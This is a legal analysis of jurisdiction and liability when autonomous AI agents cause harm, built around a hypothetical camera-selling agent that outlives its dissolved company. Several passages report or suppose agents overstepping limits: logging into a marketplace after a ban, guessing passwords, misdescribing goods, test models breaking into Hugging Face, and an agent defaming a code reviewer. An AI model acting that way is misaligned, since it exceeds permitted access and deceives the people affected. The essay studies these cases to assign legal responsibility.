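Under Article 2, the EU AI Act applies on the basis of three main connections with the EU. It covers providers (roughly, the developers) who put an AI system on the EU market, wherever they are based, and deployers established or located in the EU. It also covers providers and deployers elsewhere if "the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union".

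Ana's company fell under the second connection from the launch until its dissolution, regardless of the server in Virginia or the agent's choice of markets. A private person whose agent sells a few old lenses would probably fall outside the Act, because it exempts purely personal, non-professional use.

The third connection matters for deployers outside the EU, such as an American company whose agent finds German buyers by itself. Its drafters were mainly worried about outsourcing. In *Recital 22*'s example, a company in the EU hires a foreign operator, which runs a high-risk system abroad and sends back the result. An agent that posts its own sales listings does not fit this example well, because nobody in the EU receives its output and uses it the way an employer would use a ranking of job applicants.

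Bartylla, in *The Long-Arm Statute of the AI-Act and What to Do With It*, proposes a test for where an AI system's output is used in cases without outsourcing. If the system controls conditions in a physical place, such as the temperature in a server farm, the output is used there. If another EU law already covers similar risks, the territorial reach of that law determines the answer. In the remaining cases, the location of the affected person does. The reach of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, would therefore determine whether the AI Act covers an American agent that profiles Germans. If the agent only chats with a German buyer, the buyer's location would determine it.

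Article 2 does not mention intention, but Recital 22 limits the rule to output "intended to be used in the Union". Bartylla says that the European Parliament had put this condition in the binding text and negotiators later moved it to the recital. He thinks the relevant intention must be the deployer's or user's, since providers generally do not care where output goes, and that knowledge should be enough. On his reading, the American company would come under the Act once it had seen the German orders, even though the agent chose Germany.

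Bartylla doubts that many deployers will be unaware of where they use an output. This doubt is reasonable for a deployer who reads what the system produces, but less so for one who leaves an agent running unattended for a year. In the second case, a court would have to decide whether it is enough that the deployer should have known where the output was used. Bartylla would also exempt a provider who took all reasonable steps to keep its system's output out of the EU.

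The output rule applies to AI systems but not to the general-purpose models inside them. In *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, Hacker and Holweg (2026) argue that agents should count as AI systems with their own obligations, even though most run on general-purpose models. This seems right for the camera agent, since the model is only one part of it.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed several of the Act's dates in July 2026.

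| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices; a duty to train staff who work with AI, which the 2026 amendment softened |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including the duty to design systems so that people know they are dealing with AI |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI-generated sexual abuse material and intimate images without consent; marking of synthetic content by systems already on the market in August |
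| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products |

Most of the Act therefore began to apply almost three months after Ana dissolved her company, and trading in used cameras is not a high-risk use anyway. The developer has the duty to make clear that buyers are dealing with AI. The amendment mentions "Agentic AI", but among other emerging technologies in a list of codes for the bodies that certify high-risk systems. It sets a five-year time limit on fines for providers that the EU's AI Office supervises directly. If the infringement continues or is repeated, the five years start only when it ends.

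### Data protection and the Clearview ruling

The GDPR is a more serious matter for Ana's company. A controller is whoever decides why and how to process personal data, and Article 3(1) requires controllers to follow the GDPR for all processing connected with an establishment in the EU. The company was established in Lisbon, so the GDPR protected the Californian visitors too, even though they had never been to Europe and the agent stored their data in Virginia.

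Article 3(2) extends the GDPR to controllers with no establishment in the EU if their processing relates to one of two activities. The first is offering goods or services to people in the EU. The controller must envisage serving people there, and the evidence of this is much the same as in *Pammer*. The second is monitoring people's behaviour within the EU. The UK kept an almost identical rule after leaving the EU.

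The most important British decision on monitoring is the Upper Tribunal's *ICO v Clearview AI Inc* (2025). Clearview, an American company with no UK office, runs crawlers that copy photographs of faces from the public internet. Its software converts each face into a set of numbers, which it stores with links, captions and profile names in a database of tens of billions of images. Law enforcement and national security clients upload a photograph and get back similar faces. In May 2022 the UK's Information Commissioner fined Clearview £7,552,800. A lower tribunal ruled that the Commissioner had no jurisdiction, but the Upper Tribunal reversed that ruling.

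The judges said that monitoring needs no human involvement, rejecting the argument by Clearview's lawyer that it means actively watching or scrutinising somebody. They compared Clearview's database to a camera in a hotel lobby, which monitors the guests even if nobody looks at the recording. Automated collection and sorting are enough if they serve possible later profiling, including by somebody else. Gathering data alone is probably not enough, but Clearview had also organised it by person.

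The tribunal also held that the rule covers a company whose data processing relates to monitoring by its clients. Clearview argued for a narrower reading based on comity, the respect that states owe one another's authority. The tribunal accepted that lawmakers meant to respect comity, but it refused to adopt the narrowest reading because the rule was expressly written to cover companies abroad.

A deployer therefore cannot avoid the monitoring rule by arguing that only software looked at the data or that nobody chose the country. Clearview's general crawler collected faces from wherever it found them, and the company estimated that only 2% of its images came with location data. If the camera agent had built profiles of visitors from Manchester, Ana's company would probably have come under the UK rule even if the agent had found Manchester by itself.

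A deployer would do better to argue that it lacked the necessary purpose. The tribunal relied on European guidance that monitoring implies a specific purpose for collecting and reusing the data. Clearview built its crawlers to collect and reuse data, while Ana's company asked its agent only to sell cameras. But if the agent's conduct counts as the company's own, a regulator could reasonably infer the purpose from what the agent did with the data.

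The ruling may be overturned on appeal. Clearview says that its technology does not monitor behaviour and that a deletion order could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). The Court of Appeal scheduled the hearing for 19 to 21 October 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*), and there was no sign of a judgment by early December.

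In *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), the CJEU held that regulators can impose a GDPR fine only for an intentional or negligent infringement, but that the company's management need not have known about it. Letting an agent handle personal data for months without checking what it collects looks like negligence.

### Where a crime takes place

The starting point in international law is the *Lotus* case. In 1926 the French steamer *Lotus* hit a Turkish ship on the high seas, and eight people on the Turkish ship died. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, Turkey prosecuted the French officer who had been on watch. France argued that Turkey needed a rule allowing it to prosecute. In 1927 the Permanent Court of International Justice decided, by its president's casting vote, that Turkey could prosecute unless a rule forbade it.

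Later treaties reversed the result for collisions at sea, and most states now expect a prosecuting state to show a real link with the crime. But the court also held that a state may apply its criminal law to acts abroad but may not use its power on another state's territory without permission, and that distinction has survived. England can make what Ana does in Brazil a crime, but English police cannot arrest her there.

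The most widely accepted link is territory. A state may act if part of the offence or its result occurred there. Germany's Criminal Code treats an offence as committed both where the offender acted and where the result occurred or was meant to occur. Portugal has a similar rule. If a deployer in Lisbon has an agent that cheats a buyer in Berlin, the same offence can therefore count as committed in both countries.

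English courts traditionally looked for the place where the last element of the offence occurred. They now use a broader test, confirmed in *R v Smith (Wallace Duncan) (No 4)* (2004), under which they can try a case if a "substantial measure" of the activities that make up the crime took place in England. They may still leave the case to another country for reasons of comity. The idea came from *Libman v The Queen* (1985), in which the Supreme Court of Canada held that Canada could prosecute a Toronto telephone sales team for selling worthless mining shares to buyers in the United States, because the planning and the calls happened in Canada.

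The most useful example for agents is *R v Sheppard and Whittle* (2010), in which two men in England published racist material on a website whose server was in California, where publishing it was lawful. The Court of Appeal upheld their convictions because they had written, edited and uploaded the material in England and aimed it largely at readers there. The location of an agent's server in Virginia should likewise matter little if people in England run the agent and feel its effects.

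Parliament has replaced the general test for many offences. Under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, prosecutors need a "significant link" with the part of the UK where they bring the case. For unauthorised access, that link exists if either the accused or the computer holding the program or data was there at the time. Since 2015, the Act can also cover a UK national's conduct abroad if that conduct is a crime in the other country too.

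This is one of the few issues on which the location of a machine can decide a case. If the English marketplace keeps its data on rented servers in Ireland, and Ana was in Lisbon and is not a UK national, there is probably no significant link. Private law can treat the marketplace's place of business as the place of the intrusion, but the Act's list of links does not include the place of business.

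American law reaches further, because the CFAA protects computers used in American interstate or foreign commerce, including machines abroad whose use affects that commerce. American courts presume that federal statutes apply only within the country unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise, as it did in the CFAA. American prosecutors might not need to apply the law abroad in the camera agent's case, since every unwanted login started on a server in Virginia.

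### The cybercrime treaties

The Council of Europe's Budapest Convention of 2001 is the main treaty on computer crime. Its parties include Portugal, the UK, Germany, the United States, Canada and Brazil. Article 22 requires each party to establish jurisdiction over offences committed in its territory. The official commentary treats an attack on a computer in a country as committed there, even if the attacker is elsewhere. Parties should also establish jurisdiction over crimes their nationals commit abroad, if the conduct is a crime where it took place or if it took place outside every state's territory. They can opt out of that rule on nationals.

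The newer UN Convention against Cybercrime has a similar Article 22. It again requires states to cover offences committed in their territory. A state may also cover offences against its nationals, offences by its nationals or stateless residents, and offences against the state itself. The main addition is jurisdiction based on the victim's nationality, which could suit cases involving agents because a victim is usually easier to identify than the place where an agent acted.

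The UN Convention against Cybercrime has had little practical effect so far. According to the United Nations, it takes effect 90 days after the 40th ratification and is open for signature until 31 December 2026. Vietnam was only the third state to ratify it, in April 2026 (Viet Nam News' *Viet Nam deposits instrument of ratification for UN Convention against Cybercrime*), and there is no sign that it has come into force since. The United States did not sign at the ceremony in Hanoi, The Record reported.

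Anjum and Abdalla (2026), in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*, describe the convention as untested. States have not yet agreed on rules for their future meetings, but in January 2027 they are due to consider negotiating an additional protocol. Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, sees this as another opportunity for Russia to advance its agenda of controlling information.

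Article 22 sets out the jurisdiction rules in both the Budapest Convention and the UN Convention against Cybercrime, and neither version mentions software that picks its own targets. Territorial jurisdiction is hardly affected when software picks the target, because the targeted computer's location is the same whoever chose it. The software's choice matters a great deal for guilt, however, because both treaties define the core hacking offences as intentional.

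### Intent when nobody chose the target

Kahn and Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* that in July 2026, OpenAI models under test, one of them already on the market, entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The Next Web's *AI agents are breaking into companies on their own* points out that computer-misuse laws assume a human intruder with intent, and that no settled rule makes a developer responsible for such a break-in.

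Criminal law does not always require a human to choose the victim. Under the Computer Misuse Act, a person must intend to secure access and know that it is unauthorised, but the intent need not concern any particular computer, program or data. Somebody who tells an agent to break into whatever it can find therefore has enough intent for every system it enters.

A US appeals court applied a similar idea to self-spreading software in *United States v. Morris* (1991). In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer by guessing passwords and using security flaws. He meant it to be harmless, but it spread much faster than he expected and crashed machines across the country. Morris argued that he had not intended the damage. The court upheld his conviction because the statute required him to intend only the unauthorised access, which he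 did, even though the program picked the computers.

A prosecutor could use *Morris* against a deployer who wants break-ins and leaves the details to an agent, but not against Ana, who asked for camera sales. If her agent had guessed a password to get a competitor's price list, a prosecutor could show unauthorised access but not that any person intended it. Treating the agent as an instrument would not supply the missing intent. Someone who sends an unwitting child to steal is guilty of theft because that person intends the theft, whereas nobody intended the agent's unauthorised access.

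A deployer may become criminally liable after finding out what its agent is doing. In *R v Miller* (1983), a squatter in England fell asleep with a lit cigarette, woke to find his mattress smouldering and moved to another room. The House of Lords upheld his conviction for arson because, although he had started the fire by accident, he had to take reasonable steps to deal with it once he knew about it. A deployer who reads in the logs that an agent is breaking into accounts and leaves it running is in a similar position. No court appears to have extended *Miller* to computer misuse, and the argument would be harder because the Computer Misuse Act describes causing a computer to do something, not failing to stop it.

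The Next Web argues that even when a system is automated, a person still decides to set its goal and deploy it. That is a good reason to make the deployer pay compensation, but it is not enough for a conviction, since the goal may have been lawful. Courts could infer intent from an instruction such as "get the data whatever it takes". For deployers who are merely careless, a new offence of recklessly running an agent known to break into systems would be more honest than pretending that the software had a guilty mind on its owner's behalf. The offence would have to be narrow, or people would risk prosecution for ordinary mistakes in their instructions.

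### The official response

In June 2026, before the Hugging Face incident, the US president issued an executive order directing the Department of Justice to prioritise federal prosecutions of AI-enabled hacking. According to Baker McKenzie, this includes using "AI agents to unlawfully access data or information" for a criminal or unlawful purpose. The order does not change the law, because a president cannot create a federal crime or extend a statute's reach by order. Its reference to purpose suggests that it is mainly about people who use agents to hack, and it does little about agents that hack without their owners intending it.

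Federal cybersecurity agencies and their partners have also warned in guidance that responsibility for an agent's decisions may be hard to trace. They recommend logging, human oversight and giving an agent only the access it needs. This guidance could indirectly help prosecutors, because a deployer who keeps good logs will find it harder to deny having seen what the agent did.

After the July incident, President Trump said the White House was "looking at controls", and EU officials discussed this and similar incidents with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The Next Web. Neither response settled who was liable.

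The AI Act may not help much with incidents during testing. Article 2 excludes testing before a system is on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. If a system escaped by accident, its developer could argue that the exclusion still applies because nobody planned a real-world test. The exclusion would not apply to a model already on sale. For an unreleased model the argument is plausible, which is a problem because the models with the fewest safeguards are often still being tested.

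### What a state owes its neighbours

A state can also have duties when an agent operating from its territory harms people abroad. In the *Corfu Channel* case (1949), the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible after two British warships struck mines in its waters. The court did not find that Albania had laid the mines, but it concluded that Albania must have known about them and had not warned the ships. It said that no state may knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts that violate other states' rights.

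Dias, of the non-profit Partnership on AI, applies this kind of duty to software in Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally*. She writes that international law "arguably" requires states to exercise care when they allow people to develop and deploy AI agents in their territory. States should try to prevent or limit harm to other states and to companies and individuals abroad, whether an agent malfunctions or is misused. Because the duty concerns the state's own care, nobody has to show that the agent acted for the state.

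Dias is right to be cautious, because states disagree about whether this duty binds them online, and the UN's norms for responsible behaviour in cyberspace, which contain a similar idea, are voluntary. She also acknowledges that states usually answer for foreseeable harm, while an agent's actions may be unpredictable. The argument is stronger once a state has been warned. If the British government told the US government that a server in Virginia was attacking hospitals, and American authorities could stop it but did nothing, they would struggle to argue that the next attack was unforeseeable.

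The English marketplace's government would have to bring such a claim on its behalf, and no government will do that over a banned camera seller. No central body enforces these duties, and the UN Security Council is often deadlocked. Partnership on AI's *AI Agents & Global Governance* also lists conflicting national frameworks among the gaps. The duty is more useful as a reason for states to regulate hosts and answer one another's requests than as a way for victims to get money.

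### When several states want to act

No general rule ranks these claims, so the state where the victim's computer is located does not automatically take precedence over the state where the deployer lives. Under both cybercrime treaties, states pursuing the same conduct should consult one another where appropriate, but they are not obliged to agree.

EU countries have better arrangements for parallel cases. Prosecutors who discover one must consult each other, and the EU agency Eurojust can help them agree on which country prosecutes first. Once one member state has finally disposed of a criminal case, the others generally cannot prosecute the same person for the same acts. The Digital Omnibus repeats this protection for its new bans, where one act can lead to both a penalty under the AI Act and a criminal conviction.

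Outside such arrangements, a deployer may be punished twice. In *Gamble v. United States* (2019), the US Supreme Court confirmed that separate sovereigns may prosecute the same conduct. That case involved Alabama and the federal government, but the reasoning also covers foreign states. A conviction in Lisbon would therefore not bar a trial in Virginia, although prosecutors there might see little point in one.

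EU data protection law partly settles which regulator may act. If a company has its main establishment in an EU country, that country's authority leads on processing that crosses EU borders. A company with no establishment in the EU has no lead authority, so every national authority can act separately. Italy, Greece and France each fined Clearview €20 million, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million, for essentially the same database, in addition to the British fine. A deployer with no EU establishment could also face separate action in several countries if its agent collects data across Europe.

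### The English marketplace and the German customers

| Authority | Link with its territory | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| English prosecutors | The marketplace's computers, if they are in England | Proving that Ana knew about the ban |
| US federal prosecutors | The server in Virginia | Proving intent; a minor case |
| Portuguese prosecutors | The launch and any decision in Lisbon to leave the agent running | Proving intent |
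| German prosecutors | The buyers' losses | No person may have meant to deceive them |
| Portuguese data protection authority | The company's establishment in Lisbon | The company dissolved in May 2026 |
| California's privacy regulators | The visitors in California | The company is probably too small for the state's main privacy act |

The marketplace's best chance of a prosecution is evidence of what Ana herself knew and did. A civil court might hold the company to a notice in an inbox that only the agent read, but the Computer Misuse Act requires actual knowledge. If Ana never saw the ban, she did not know that the logins were unauthorised. If she read it in March 2026 and told the agent to use a different account, the case would be fairly strong. If she read it and did nothing, the prosecution would need an argument like the one in *Miller*. The marketplace should therefore have addressed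 the ban to Ana by name and asked her to reply.

For the 400 German customers, regulators are more useful than prosecutors. A buyer worried about what happened to their address can complain to a German data protection authority, which would pass a cross-border case to its Portuguese counterpart if the company still existed. German and Portuguese consumer authorities can also ask each other to act against misleading listings. Neither route requires proof that somebody at the company chose to sell in Germany, because the company was in the EU from the start.

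If Ana had kept the agent going from Brazil after the dissolution, she might have become the controller herself. A German authority would then have to show that she envisaged selling to people in the EU, which would be easy if she could see the stream of orders from Germany. A Portuguese authority would no longer lead the case, and Ana would probably have had to appoint a representative in the EU.

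Fraud is much harder to prove. If the agent described broken cameras as working, German prosecutors have jurisdiction because German law treats the buyers' losses as a result of the offence that occurred in Germany. But fraud under German law requires an intention to deceive and to make an unlawful gain, so carelessness is not enough. A prosecutor could use messages showing that Ana knew about the complaints and let the descriptions stand as evidence of intent. Without such messages, the buyers still have contract claims, but prosecutors probably have no criminal case.

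California's main privacy act covers a business only if it has annual revenue above roughly $26 million, handles the data of at least 100,000 consumers or households, or earns at least half its revenue from selling or sharing personal data. A company that sold 900 cameras could reach the second threshold only through visitors to its website. Regulators probably cannot use the act against such a company, even though the visitors and their devices were in the state. The visitors may have claims under other California laws.

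## Deciding who answers when the deployer is gone

The camera agent kept trading until 31 October 2026, at least five months after Ana dissolved the company that ran it. A buyer in Ontario received a broken camera that September from a seller that no longer existed. Ana could have prevented the sale by switching the agent off before she left, but that does not automatically make her liable.

The answer depends on how the deployer left.

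| What happened to the deployer | Who answers for earlier harm | Who answers for later harm |
|---|---|---|
| Moved abroad | The deployer | The deployer |
| Lost access | The deployer | Usually the deployer, especially if it never asked anyone to stop the agent |
| Cannot be identified | The deployer, once somebody finds out who it is | The same |
| Died | The estate | The estate, if the deployer's own carelessness caused the harm; otherwise whoever took over the agent |
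| Dissolved | The company while it can still face lawsuits, then often its owners, up to what they received | Unclear, but the people who left the agent running are the best candidates |
| Made the software impossible to stop | Its makers, if they were at fault | Its makers, if they foresaw the harm or kept supporting the software |

### A deployer who still exists

Moving abroad changes very little. If Ana had moved to Brazil but kept the company, the company would still have answered for the agent's sales in September, as it did for those in January. Her move would mainly have made it harder to collect the money.

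The Hamm court's test was whether the company could influence its chatbot. A deployer without a password has lost the easiest way to do that, but it can usually still prove its identity to the host, cancel the payment card or ask the developer to close the account. If it has tried none of these, it has a poor argument that it had no influence.

In American tort law, section 39 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts also requires someone whose earlier conduct created a continuing risk of physical harm to take reasonable care to prevent or limit that harm, even if the conduct was lawful. This is roughly the civil counterpart of *Miller*, the case of the squatter and the smouldering mattress. The duty would apply to a company that lost control of a delivery robot, but it fits the camera agent badly because that agent's victims lost money, reputation and privacy rather than suffering physical harm.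 German courts also expect anyone who creates a source of danger to take reasonable precautions, but the main negligence provision of the German Civil Code does not protect purely financial interests.

A deployer that nobody can identify is just as liable as one that can be identified. Jordi Weinstock, a lecturer at Harvard Law School, gives an example in Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf*. An agent offered code to an open-source project and, after a human on the project rejected it, spread false rumours about that person. Weinstock classes the agent as a fox, a fairly harmless animal without an owner. It would be more accurate to say that its owner is unknown, since somebody must have started the agent. He is more convincing about a future in which agents set up other agents through thousands of layers, until nobody can connect the harm with any person.

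### A deployer who dies

Suppose Ana had run the agent in her own name and died in May 2026. Under section 3.07 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a principal's death ends the agent's actual authority only once the agent has notice of the death. The rule protects a human agent who keeps working in good faith. Applied literally to software, it would let a forgotten agent keep its authority until someone notified it of the death. Apparent authority can last even longer, because it ends only when outsiders can no longer reasonably believe the agent is authorized.

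Since an AI agent is not a legal agent, section 3.07 is only an analogy. Not every country has the same rule either, and in Germany a mandate normally survives the death of the person who gave it. It makes more sense to ask who was using the software. For a sale made the day after the funeral, that might be nobody. Three months later, it could well be an executor who knew about the agent and let it earn money for the estate. In English law, an executor who carries on a dead person's business is personally liable for the new debts, but usually has a right to recover the money from the estate.

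Claims for earlier harm mostly survive against the estate, but there are traps:

- In England, the Law Reform (Miscellaneous Provisions) Act 1934 excludes defamation, so the Munich dealer's defamation claim would die with Ana if English law applied.
- California gives claimants one year from the death for most claims, even if the ordinary time limit is longer.
- In many countries, heirs do not have to pay more than they inherit. Brazil is one of them, and its law would probably govern the estate if Ana had settled there.

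The 1934 Act also covers harm that occurs after the death. If the dead person would have been liable for their act had they lived until the damage occurred, the law treats the claim as having existed before they died. An owner who carelessly launched an agent in April and died in May could therefore leave the estate liable for what the agent did in June. The rule is sensible for agents that run for a long time, since the careless decision often comes months before the harm.

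### A company that dissolves

The law of the place where a company was formed normally decides whether the company still exists. In Portugal, a dissolved company remains a legal person until the commercial register records that its liquidation has closed. Portugal also has a fast procedure for companies whose members declare that no assets or debts remain. The camera agent's timeline assumes that Ana completed the whole process in May 2026. If she had only started it, the company could still be sued.

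Once a Portuguese company has been wound up, its former members are liable for its unpaid debts up to the amount they received in the winding-up. Ana was the only member. If the company had €20,000 left and she took it, the dealer could claim that money from her as a former member, but not her other savings. She was probably also the liquidator, and a liquidator who wrongly declares that creditors have been paid or provided for can be personally liable.

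Delaware, where many American companies are incorporated, continues a dissolved corporation's legal existence for three years so that it can sue, be sued and settle its affairs. The statute expressly bars it from continuing its former business. A Delaware corporation that dissolved in May 2026 could therefore face a lawsuit over the January accusation until May 2029, but its agent's new sales in September would have no proper legal basis. Before distributing its assets, the corporation must also provide for unknown claims that, given the facts it knows, are likely to arise within ten years. A company that knows its agent is still running would probably have difficulty arguing that it expected no such claims.

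English law goes further and lets a claimant ask a court to restore a dissolved company to the register, normally within six years. The company then counts as having existed throughout, so the agent's September sales would become the sales of an existing company. The restored company may have no money, but a claimant can sometimes claim directly against its liability insurer.

An English company must not apply for voluntary removal from the register if it has traded in the previous three months, and breaking this rule is an offence. A director has a defence if they did not know about the trading and could not reasonably have known. An owner whose agent sold 60 cameras that spring would struggle to show that they could not reasonably have known.

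None of these systems directly covers harm that a company's software first causes after the company has dissolved. A claimant's best argument is that the company was careless before it dissolved, because it made no arrangements to stop the agent. On that argument, the company still existed when it was careless, even though the damage came later.

### The keeper of an escaped animal

Section 6 of the Animals Act 1971 addresses a similar problem in English law. A keeper is anyone who owns an animal or has it in their possession. A person who stops owning or possessing the animal remains its keeper "until another person becomes a keeper", so someone who abandons an animal is still its keeper.

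A keeper's liability depends on the species. Keepers of dangerous species, such as tigers, are liable even if they were not at fault, subject to a few defences. For ordinary species, the claimant must generally show that the harm was of a kind the animal was likely to cause or that was likely to be severe, that this likelihood was due to characteristics that are unusual in the species or appear only in particular circumstances, and that the keeper knew about those characteristics.

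Applied to AI agents, the continuing-keeper rule would make a deployer responsible until the agent stopped or somebody else took it over, even if the deployer lost the password or moved to Brazil. The deployer could end this responsibility at any time by shutting the agent down, which is the behaviour the law should encourage.

Some parts of section 6 need changing. A host has the agent on its machines, so a rule based on possession could make the host a keeper, along with every other company whose servers the agent uses. A better rule would depend on who set the agent's goal or later took control of it. The Act also protects a person who takes in an animal only to prevent damage or return it to its owner. A host that suspends an agent and preserves its logs should have the same protection, because otherwise it would be safer for the host to do nothing.

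The rule also works only if the keeper still exists. Ana's company would remain the keeper after May 2026, but that would not help the buyer in Ontario. Lawmakers could fix this by making the people who controlled a company the keepers of any agent it leaves running. This would be an exception to limited liability, but a narrow one, because those people could avoid it by switching off the agent before dissolving the company.

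Stone and Stone's *Python Hunting* compares abandoned AI-controlled machines with the Burmese pythons in Florida's Everglades. Pet owners and breeders who can no longer be identified probably released the first snakes. Raccoon and opossum populations there have fallen by 99%. Stone and Stone accept that tort law can work when a machine has a traceable, solvent owner, insurance or hardware worth selling, but argue that it cannot when there is nobody to sue or the damage far exceeds what the owner can pay.

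The comparison is useful mostly for what it implies about timing. No court could have made the first python owners pay for the damage to the Everglades, even if it had found them, so Florida had to rely on permits for owners and bounties for hunters. A camera agent can't breed, though, and it usually needs a paid server. Stone and Stone write mainly about robots and other physical objects, which can outlast their owners, but most software agents stop running when the server bill goes unpaid.

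### Tornado Cash and code that outlives control

Tornado Cash is the best test so far of what happens when developers make their own software impossible to stop. It makes cryptocurrency hard to trace by letting users deposit coins in a shared pool and withdraw the same amount to a different account. The pools are smart contracts, programs that run on a blockchain, which is a ledger kept by many independent computers. The developers uploaded them in 2019 and permanently gave up the power to change them in 2020, in a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants.

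North Korean hackers used Tornado Cash to launder stolen money. In 2022 the US Treasury put it on a sanctions list. The listing barred Americans from dealing with it, according to Morgan Lewis' *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC's Tornado Cash Sanctions* (2024). Six users sued. The law let the government block "property" in which a foreign person had an interest. Writing for a federal appeals court in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), Judge Willett reasoned that property must be something that can be owned, and that ownership requires at least some control and the ability to exclude others. Nobody could change Tornado Cash's pools, remove them or keep anyone out of them, so they were not property and the Treasury could not block them.

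The sanctions on Tornado Cash had not worked well. As Willett pointed out, the pools kept running and the North Koreans could still withdraw their money. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

*Van Loon* has a limited effect on AI agents. The judges distinguished the unchangeable pools from other Tornado Cash contracts that the developers could still disconnect. BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash* concludes that the reasoning would not seem to protect an organisation that keeps some control over its service. The camera agent ran on one rented server, which the host could have turned off. An agent would come closer to the unchangeable pools if it ran a freely downloadable model on many anonymous computers and paid for them in cryptocurrency. Even then, the owner of each computer could disconnect it.

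The ruling also protected only the software, and courts have been much harder on the people who made it. In May 2024 a Dutch court sentenced Alexey Pertsev, one of the three founders, to five years and four months in prison for money laundering. He had argued that the design made it impossible for him to prevent abuse. According to Rechtspraak's *Developer of Tornado Cash gets jail sentence for laundering billions of dollars*, the judges replied that he should have built in the ability to act against abuse if he had wanted it. They linked $1.2 billion of the laundered money to 36 thefts.

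According to DeFi Education Fund's *Can Code Commit a Crime?* (2026), Pertsev's lawyer on appeal, Judith de Boer, asks whether a developer should answer "in eternity" for what other people do with code that nobody can change. She compares him to a car manufacturer whose car is used as a getaway vehicle. The question is fair, but Pertsev took part in chat groups that discussed the hacks and kept developing Tornado Cash until his arrest in August 2022. The verdict therefore does not settle whether a developer who gave up control in 2020 and never worked on the project again would be liable. Bijzonder Strafrecht's *Kritiek op vonnis in de Tornado Cash-zaak* reports criticism that the judges did not properly establish what Pertsev knew at the time of each act.

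The appeal may depend partly on how much control Pertsev still had. Nobody could change the pools, but the website that most people supposedly used to reach them could still be changed. *Pertsev Appeal* (L0la L33tz, 2025), an account based on one person who attended a preliminary hearing, reports that the prosecution's evidence that most people used the website came from 123 records, collected from a single intermediary in one week. The defence called the sample too small. As of mid-2026 the court had set no date for the appeal hearing, and the moderator of a panel on the case hoped it would take place in 2027.

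In August 2025 a New York jury convicted another founder, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on the charges of money laundering and breaking sanctions. In March 2026 prosecutors asked to retry him on those two charges.

A deployer who deliberately removes the off switch should expect to be held responsible, as under the Dutch approach, at least in a civil case. Giving up control is a decision, and the deployer can usually foresee some of the harm. Prison is harder to justify on that basis alone. Criminal liability ought to depend more on whether the deployer later learned of the harm and kept supporting the agent than on how the agent was originally designed.

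### Who is still within reach

When the deployer is gone, a claimant will turn to the companies that made the agent's run possible. These companies are easier to find, but each is liable only if it breached a duty of its own.

#### The developer and its chain

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must transpose by 9 December 2026, starts with the manufacturer of the defective product. The maker of a defective component can also be liable, and an AI model inside an agent program could be a component. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can turn to others in this order:

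1. The importer, or an authorised representative whom the manufacturer has appointed in writing.
2. A fulfilment company that stores, packs or ships the product, if there is no importer or representative in the EU.
3. A distributor, if the victim cannot identify anyone above and the distributor does not name such a person within a month of being asked.
4. An online marketplace, on similar conditions, if it presents the product in a way that makes consumers think the marketplace supplies it.

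As Fossati explains, each member state's national rules on jurisdiction apply to defendants established outside the EU. Suing a Portuguese importer instead would bring the claim back under the EU rules and give victims a defendant closer to home.

The chain works better for physical goods than for software. A person in Lisbon who subscribes to an agent on a Californian website may deal with no importer, warehouse or shop. Unless the developer has appointed a representative, there may be nobody in the EU to sue. The directive allows, but does not require, member states to set up compensation schemes for victims when the liable persons are insolvent or have ceased to exist.

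The directive eases the claimant's burden of proof. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove a defect or its link with the damage, a court can presume the missing element once the claimant shows that it is likely, though the defendant may rebut the presumption. That could help when the deployer has disappeared with the passwords and logs. A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have let courts presume a link between a defendant's fault and an AI system's output in some cases. Fossati notes that the Commission withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

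None of this helps the camera agent's victims, because the directive does not cover their kinds of loss, and only natural persons can claim under it.

#### Representatives

Several EU laws require foreign companies to appoint a local representative, but the representative's liability varies. Under the AI Act, foreign developers of high-risk systems and many developers of general-purpose models need one. The representative keeps documents and deals with the authorities but does not compensate victims. Deployers do not need a representative, so the AI Act provides no local contact for an American company whose agent sells in Germany.

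Data protection law has a similar weakness. In *Rondón v LexisNexis Risk Solutions* (2021), the English High Court rejected a claim seeking to hold a foreign controller's representative liable in the controller's place. By contrast, the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates hosts and platforms, allows authorities to hold a foreign provider's representative liable for breaches of the Act. That model would suit deployers better, provided small sellers could share a representative at a reasonable price.

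#### The host and the payment provider

Hosts generally have no duty to supervise their customers. Under the Digital Services Act, a host is not liable for illegal content it stores if it has no actual knowledge of the content and acts quickly after learning of it. The host in Virginia offered its service to a customer in Lisbon, so the Act probably covered it. A precise notice about what the agent was storing would make it much harder for the host to claim this exemption. The notice needs evidence, because if hosts disconnected customers on request, competitors could get them disconnected just by asking.

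The payment provider is the most useful company for buyers. Card networks let customers dispute a payment for goods that never arrived or did not match the description, often within about 120 days. The buyer in Ontario may get the money back that way without finding Ana or working out which country's law applies. The provider should also know who opened the account, and it has good reason to ask questions if the account holder has dissolved. The provider is not liable for a false accusation merely because it processed the seller's payments.

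### Expiry dates and successors

All these claims come after the harm. It would be cheaper to prevent agents from outliving their deployers in the first place.

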